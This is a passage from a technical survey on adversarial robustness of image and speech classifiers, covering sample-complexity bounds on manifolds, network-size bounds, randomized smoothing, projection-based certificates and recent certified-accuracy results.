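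Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extend the analysis to robust error averaged over inputs. They assume that the inputs fill a D-dimensional cube, with a density bounded away from zero everywhere. If f has smoothness β, which for β = 1 roughly means that its slope is bounded, the best possible average error is of order

ε^min(1,β) + n^(−β/(2β + D)).

An estimator with good average accuracy without an adversary can still fail to achieve this rate. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that is wrong only at about eⁿ evenly spaced points. These points have total probability zero, so they don't affect the average error, but an adversary with a budget of e^(−n) can always reach one. Their method avoids such isolated errors by dividing the cube into cells and fitting one polynomial per cell. It averages over a region at least as wide as the perturbation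 budget.

By this formula, halving the second term takes 2^(2 + D/β) times as many examples. For β = 1 and D = 3,072, that is a factor of 2^3074. If k = 20 could replace D, the factor would be 2^22, or about four million, which is much smaller but still exponential in k. Greater smoothness would reduce it further, because the exponent depends on k/β. With β = 10, the factor for k = 20 is only 16.

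This replacement does not follow from the stated rates, because data on a lower-dimensional set have no density in the D-dimensional cube. It is easy to justify for a flat k-dimensional cube, since the learner can move each input to the nearest point of the flat cube and then apply the k-dimensional result. Moving the inputs this way never lengthens a Euclidean perturbation.

The theorem for worst-input error still applies on a curved manifold, because it holds for any set of inputs in D dimensions, but it requires the perturbed input to stay in that set, so it covers only on-manifold attacks. Peng and Yang do not treat attacks that leave the manifold, but their argument extends to them if the learner knows the manifold. For any received point z, on or off the manifold, the learner predicts the midpoint of its highest and lowest estimates at manifold points within ε of z. These points are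 at most 2ε apart, so if f changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, the second term is at most Lε. The first term is the ordinary worst-input error on the manifold, so D matters only if it affects ordinary regression.

For ordinary regression, *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) proves that neural networks achieve a rate whose exponent depends on k log D instead of D when the inputs lie near a k-dimensional manifold. The log D factor greatly increases the number of examples the bound requires. With k = 20 and D = 3,072, k log D is about 161, so halving the error bound when β = 1 takes about 10^49 times as many examples. If the exponent depended on k alone, it would take four million times as many. Because this is an upper bound on the error, networks may do much better.

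The guarantee for neural networks under attack is weaker. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) also gives only an upper bound on the excess robust risk, n^(−β/(2D + 3β)) up to a logarithmic factor.

Peng and Yang's formula also gives the budget at which the adversary starts to matter. For β = 1, it is about n^(−1/(2 + k)) on a flat k-dimensional cube. With k = 20 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.61 in units of the cube's side, ignoring constants. Below that budget, the ordinary estimation error is larger than the error the adversary adds. When the learner assumes so little about f, robustness seems to require few additional examples mainly because ordinary learning already requires so many.

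### Network size

Li and colleagues asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs to classify robustly. Let r be half the smallest max-norm distance between the two classes, and let the budget ε be less than r. For general data in the D-dimensional unit cube, about (1/(r − ε))^D parameters are enough. For data on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional manifold, the bound falls to about

(√D/(r − ε))^(c·k log D)

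for some constant c.

The construction starts from a function that compares an input's distances to the two classes. This function changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, and its sign stays the same under every perturbation smaller than r. A network that approximates the function closely enough is robust to perturbations up to ε, and the network can be smaller if the approximation has to be accurate only on the manifold.

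The manifold bound still depends on D, which appears in the base and, as a logarithm, in the exponent. With r = 0.1, ε = 0.05, k = 20 and D = 3,072, the general bound is about 10^3997 parameters and the manifold bound is about 10^489 if c is 1. The theorem also restricts the adversary to the manifold. The network approximates the distance function only there, so its outputs elsewhere are unconstrained. The bound therefore does not establish how large a network must be to resist off-manifold attacks.

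Li and colleagues' lower bound is also exponential in k. On manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, such as spheres, some pairs of classes require at least order

(2r√(D/k))^(−k/2)

parameters for low robust risk. This grows with k only while 2r√(D/k) is below 1. For k = 20 and D = 3,072, r must be less than 0.04. At r = 8/255, the smallest separation that allows the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the formula gives about 12 parameters before constants, so the bound explains nothing about the size of actual image classifiers.

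This lower bound does not isolate the effect of robustness either, because the two classes can have a complicated boundary even without an adversary. Li and colleagues isolate it with a result for classes that a flat boundary can separate. They place points on a grid in all coordinates but the last and shift each point slightly up or down in the last coordinate according to its label. An adversary can undo the shift, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the grid position alone. A family of networks that can do this for every choice of labels has a VC dimension of at least a constant times the number of grid positions, which is exponential in D. The VC dimension of a network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the networks must be exponentially large.

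### An exponential number of examples

Li and colleagues bound the number of parameters, but their grid also gives a lower bound on the number of examples. Let the first k − 1 coordinates be 0 or 1, let coordinate k be 0.01 for positive inputs and −0.01 for negative ones, and set the other D − k coordinates to zero. A coin toss assigns a single label to each combination of the first k − 1 coordinates. The data lie on a k-dimensional subspace, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.1 in max norm.

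The sign of coordinate k is enough for ordinary accuracy. The adversary can set that coordinate to zero, but it cannot disguise the others, since rounding recovers them. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, but it is a table with 2^(k−1) entries, one for each combination of the other coordinates' rounded values. The learner can only guess the label of a combination missing from the training data. With k = 20 there are 524,288 combinations, and if all are equally likely, any method needs about 363,000 examples to reduce its expected robust risk to one quarter. With k = 40 it needs about 380 billion. The ambient dimension D does not affect these numbers.

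This is consistent with the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which compares robust and ordinary learning for the same family. Here ordinary learning succeeds with halfspaces, but for most choices of labels no halfspace is robust. A family that contains the robust classifier for every choice of labels has a VC dimension of at least 2^(k−1), so the number of examples in the theorem is also exponential in k. Robustness can thus require more examples because it requires a richer family, even if it does not increase the number needed within a given family.

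Replacing D with k can therefore still leave the required number of samples exponential in k. For well-separated classes, exponentially many samples are also enough, because the nearest-neighbour classifier only needs samples that cover the manifold, and the size of such a cover is exponential in k.

Whether real data come close to this worst case depends on how complicated their labels are. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, studied this for ordinary accuracy. They trained networks to separate two intertwined spirals and counted the examples needed to reach a given test accuracy. They raised the intrinsic dimension from 1 to as much as 11 by adding random coordinates, and raised the ambient dimension by adding zeros. They then rotated the data to hide the zeros.

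The ambient dimension had no significant effect. Extra intrinsic dimensions significantly increased the number of examples needed only when the spirals were tightly wound, and the winding had a larger effect than k. A high intrinsic dimension may therefore require few extra examples when the boundary between the classes is simple. But robust learning depends on the robust boundary. In the grid example, the ordinary boundary is flat and robust learning still needs exponentially many examples, so measuring how entangled the clean classes are would not reveal the difficulty.

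## Certified robustness from low-rank representations

A certificate guarantees that a trained classifier's prediction at one input will not change under any perturbation within a given distance, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Projecting inputs onto a low-dimensional subspace can strengthen certificates for both Euclidean and max-norm perturbations.

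### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier f, including a large neural network. It adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x, records the label that f gives, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

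R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 99% and p_B is 1%, then R is 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by about 8/255 each.

The proof for two classes bounds how far a perturbation δ can lower the probability p_A. The worst-case f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and for that f the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ). This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R because p_B is 1 − p_A. No larger radius can be certified without further knowledge of f. If f is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and R is the exact distance from x to the boundary.

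Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all the copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. Their ImageNet classifiers had certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2.

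The ambient dimension D does not appear in the formula, but it can affect how much noise f tolerates. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a b × b block, a classifier that averages the blocks tolerates b times as much noise. Its certified radius therefore grows by a factor of b, as does the best achievable Euclidean robustness.

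### Noise inside a subspace

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues use principal component analysis of unlabelled images to choose a low-dimensional subspace, of dimension r, then project every input onto it and add noise only within it. Noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√D in the full D-dimensional space but only about σ√r in the subspace, so σ can be larger by a factor of √(D/r) for the same length. With r = 200 for each 1,024-pixel colour channel, this factor is about 2.3.

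The method adds only one linear layer, a projection, in front of the network. Adding ordinary noise to all D coordinates and then projecting gives the same distribution as projecting first and then adding noise inside the subspace.

They compared their classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an earlier method by Salman and colleagues, which trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples. For a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1, the earlier method had a natural accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of about 50%, while the projected classifier had about 65%. The earlier method did better at very small radii because projection discards some detail that helps identify the image.

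The noise in the best networks was much weaker than the factor of 2.3 would allow. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues multiplied that factor by a constant λ and found that λ = 0.5 worked best, which made σ about 13% larger than in the earlier method. They tuned λ for their own method but used the earlier paper's noise levels for the comparison, which may account for part of the difference.

The argument from total length also overstates what projection can achieve. If the data lie exactly on the subspace, the noise outside it is independent of both the image and the noise inside it. The best classifier of noisy inputs therefore ignores the outside noise and can tolerate the same σ with or without a projection layer. Projection helps a network by removing the need to learn from noisy training images which directions to ignore. This may reduce the amount of training data needed, but the experiments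 do not test it.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead reduce the dimension by splitting each image into two smaller ones and smoothing them separately. They start from an upper bound on the certified radius that falls as 1/√D. Enlarged images do not follow this trend, so it cannot hold for every dataset. With sub-images of dimensions D₁ and D₂, their new bound is proportional to 1/√D₁ + 1/√D₂. For two equal halves, the sum is about 2.8/√D, so splitting improves the constant but not the dependence on D.

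### Unlimited changes outside the subspace

A classifier that projects its input onto a subspace has a certified region larger than a ball. If the smoothed classifier has certified radius R inside the subspace, the full classifier is robust to every perturbation whose projection is shorter than R, regardless of the size of the discarded component. The certified region is a cylinder that extends without limit in the D − r discarded directions.

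Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, measured the volume of the certified region within the cube of possible images. When they projected CIFAR-10 images onto 450 dimensions, the median certified volume was at least 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than with ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%.

The volume gain is less dramatic than it looks, because stretching a region by a factor of 2.5 in every direction produces about the same gain in 3,072 dimensions. The certified radii inside the subspace were similar to those from ordinary smoothing. A Euclidean adversary can use its whole budget inside the subspace, so the larger volume does not imply higher certified accuracy at a given Euclidean budget.

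The extra region covers attacks that fool ordinary networks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 network by perturbing images only in directions outside the 620 that hold 99% of the variance. With about four times the max-norm budget, these attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones. A person could still easily recognise the perturbed images.

The drawback of projection is that the classifier cannot use any detail outside its subspace, even if that detail identifies the object. Pfrommer and colleagues recommend keeping enough dimensions to capture 95% to 99% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, this takes hundreds of dimensions, far more than estimates of the intrinsic dimension k.

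### From Euclidean to max-norm certificates

Smoothing alone turns a Euclidean radius of R into a max-norm radius of R/√D. After projection, the divisor is the projection's ∞→2 norm, ‖Π‖∞→2, which lies between √r and √D. The table shows the max-norm radius that corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1. Its last column uses the norms that Awasthi, Jain and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 in the cosine-transform representation.

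| Input | No projection | Lowest possible norm | Norm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour channel, r = 200 | 8/255 | 18/255 | 15/255 |
| Three channels, r = 600 | 4.6/255 | 10.4/255 | 8.4/255 |

Changing the shape of the noise does not avoid the loss of √D in the worst case. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* for guarantees that must hold for every base classifier. Such a guarantee requires noise that hides every allowed perturbation. If a test could distinguish the noise from a shifted copy, a base classifier could use that test to change its answer when the adversary makes the shift.

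A max-norm budget of ε allows shifts of length ε√D in at least D/2 mutually perpendicular directions. To hide these shifts, the noise needs a variance of order ε²D in each of those directions. The standard deviation in almost every pixel must therefore be of order ε√D. Gaussian noise achieves this order, so dividing its Euclidean radius by √D gives an almost optimal max-norm radius. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently in each coordinate.

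Gaussian smoothing needs a σ of about 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and 5.2 for a standard ImageNet photograph to certify a budget of 8/255 when p_A is 99%. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 5.2 would obscure the photograph.

The theorem does not apply to classifiers that project their input onto the subspace, because it concerns guarantees that must hold for every base classifier. These classifiers ignore everything outside the subspace, so the noise only has to mask the projected perturbations.

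### Bounding the ∞→2 norm

A valid certificate needs an upper bound on ‖Π‖∞→2, because underestimating the norm would overstate the certified radius. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, and searching for a worst-case perturbation gives only a lower bound.

The square of the norm is the largest value of xᵀΠx over vectors x whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Suppose we find non-negative numbers y₁, …, y_D such that

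xᵀΠx ≤ Σ yᵢxᵢ² for every x.

Each xᵢ² is at most 1, so the sum of the yᵢ is an upper bound on the squared norm. Finding the smallest such sum is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. That sum is at most π/2 times the true squared norm, so the bound on the norm is at most about 25% too high.

General-purpose solvers are slow at this size, so Awasthi, Jain and colleagues use a multiplicative-weights algorithm:

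1. Give every coordinate a weight αᵢ of 1, so that the weights add up to D.
2. Find the smallest λ for which xᵀΠx ≤ λΣαᵢxᵢ² holds for every x. This takes one eigenvalue computation. The numbers yᵢ = λαᵢ then satisfy the condition above, so λD is a valid bound on the squared norm.
3. Take the x for which the two sides are equal, scaled so that Σαᵢxᵢ² = D. Some of its coordinates may be outside the allowed range. Raise the weights of those coordinates, lower the others, and return to step 2.

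In the first round λ is 1, which gives the trivial bound √D on the norm. Later rounds can lower it. For example, if r coordinate axes span the subspace, moving all the weight onto those axes lowers the bound to √r. Every round gives a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time and keep the smallest one.

On random positive semidefinite matrices with 4,500 rows, the algorithm took about nine minutes and a commercial solver took 93. The values they computed differed by less than 0.5%.

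### Finding accurate and robust projections

The projection onto the subspace that principal component analysis finds can have a large ∞→2 norm. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues look for a projection with an ∞→2 norm of at most κ and a small reconstruction error, which is the squared length that projection removes from the data.

The algorithm first solves an easier convex problem that replaces the projection with a symmetric matrix X whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most r. It then takes the eigenvectors of X whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold and keeps up to r of them, choosing those that capture the most data. With a threshold of one half, the projection Π onto these eigenvectors satisfies xᵀΠx ≤ 2xᵀXx for every x, so this rounding step at most doubles the bound on the squared norm.

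Combining this with the factor of π/2 from the semidefinite bound gives a norm of at most √π ≈ 1.77 times κ. The reconstruction error is at most three times that of the best subspace with norm κ. If the algorithm may keep more than r dimensions, it can bring the error arbitrarily close to the best possible, but with a larger norm.

These constants can make the guarantee uninformative for images. If the projection onto the best subspace for one colour channel of CIFAR-10 had a norm of 20, the algorithm would guarantee a norm of at most 35, but every projection in 1,024 dimensions has a norm of at most 32. The algorithm is also too slow to use in practice.

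Awasthi, Jain and colleagues therefore use a faster method without this guarantee. They choose some directions by ordinary principal component analysis and the rest by sparse principal component analysis, which favours directions with few large coordinates. They then compute an upper bound on the norm of each combined subspace and keep the subspace with the lowest bound among those with small enough reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 this gave norms of about 17.4 for each channel and 30.2 for all three combined, with a relative reconstruction error of at most 3.5%. The resulting classifiers had much higher certified max-norm accuracy than the unprojected ones, whose Euclidean radii were divided by 55.4 to get max-norm radii.

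Speech recordings have similar structure. For short frames of 1,200 values in the cosine-transform representation, 200-dimensional subspaces lost about 5% of the signal. Their norms were between 21 and 25, compared with a maximum of 34.6.

In all these guarantees, the max norm applies to changes in the cosine-transform coefficients, not in the pixels. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to measure perturbations, because large changes to a few coefficients are visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. But some barely noticeable changes are also large by this measure. Brightening every pixel of one channel by 8/255 changes a single coefficient by about 1, which is 30 times the max-norm radius of 0.033 that they obtain from a Euclidean radius of 1. In the pixel representation, a subspace that contains uniform images has a norm of √D, so converting a Euclidean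 radius to a max-norm radius offers no gain.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best Euclidean certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. If no output changes by more than one unit per unit of Euclidean distance, half the gap between the two highest outputs is a certified radius, which can be computed without sampling.

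*LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to billions of parameters. It criticizes smoothing because smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability and each takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network.

Some of the strongest smoothed classifiers first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Like the linear projection, the denoiser moves a noisy input back towards natural images, but it can follow a curved manifold. It also introduces distortions. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) significantly improved the Euclidean certificates by making the classifier robust to these distortions.

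*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses structure in the internal features of a pretrained network. On ImageNet, its method has higher certified accuracy than all the leading methods in its comparison except those that use diffusion models, and it runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods. Smoothing with adversarial training, one of the older methods in the comparison, reaches 45% at radius 1 and 28% at radius 2, compared with 37% and 19% for the method of Cohen and colleagues.

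Researchers usually test max-norm certificates in pixel space. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice and uses budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the undisputed leaders at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The cosine-transform results above use a different perturbation set, so they are not comparable with these.

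### Certificates and sample cost

A certificate holds for a classifier regardless of how many examples it was trained on. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite certified radius everywhere. The experiments above vary the noise and the projection, but measuring sample cost would require training on datasets of different sizes and comparing certified accuracy.

Smoothing nevertheless yields a sample bound indirectly because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it reduces robust classification to ordinary classification of noisy inputs. To certify a Euclidean budget of 1 with σ = 0.5 and two classes, the base classifier must label at least 97.7% of the noisy copies of an input correctly. If the learner already knows an r-dimensional subspace that contains the data, classifying these copies is a learning problem in r dimensions, whatever D is. The bound may be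 loose, because classifying noisy inputs can be harder than robust classification.

The learner must also find the subspace. Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, study this for Gaussian data when an adversary may change every coordinate of every training example by up to ε. The learner looks for the r directions with the most variance, and κ is the ∞→2 norm of the projection onto them. If κε is small enough, an efficient algorithm needs on the order of

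r²κ⁴ log D/η²

examples to bring the squared error of the estimated subspace within η of a limit set by the tampering. The formula omits a factor that depends on how clearly the r directions stand out from the rest. An algorithm with unlimited computing time needs only r²κ² log D/η². Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, efficient algorithms cannot close this gap.

These sample sizes depend on D mainly through κ. For r = 20 and D = 3,072, r²κ² is 8,000 if κ is √r, its smallest possible value, and about 1.2 million if κ is √D. For the efficient algorithm, r²κ⁴ rises from 160,000 to about 3.8 billion over the same range. Two subspaces of the same dimension can therefore have very different sample bounds, depending on their orientation relative to the coordinate axes.

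More data cannot remove the error from tampering, which is of order √r·κε. The same is true when a learner estimates a mean. An adversary who adds ε to every coordinate of every example shifts the mean by ε√D, and the learner cannot detect the shift. If the learner knows that only s coordinates of the mean are nonzero, it can ignore the others and reduce the error to ε√s.

These bounds concern the accuracy of the estimated subspace rather than robust risk. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues bound robust risk for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In their model, the best ordinary classifier relies on many coordinates with weak signals, and a max-norm adversary can raise its error to at least one half. Projecting onto a subspace with a small norm κ reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat but keeps the robust error low if the projected class means are far enough apart compared with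 the noise and κε. They prove that an efficient algorithm can find such a classifier from a number of labelled examples that is polynomial in D. The theorem does not specify the polynomial, so it does not establish whether the low-dimensional structure reduces the number of examples needed.
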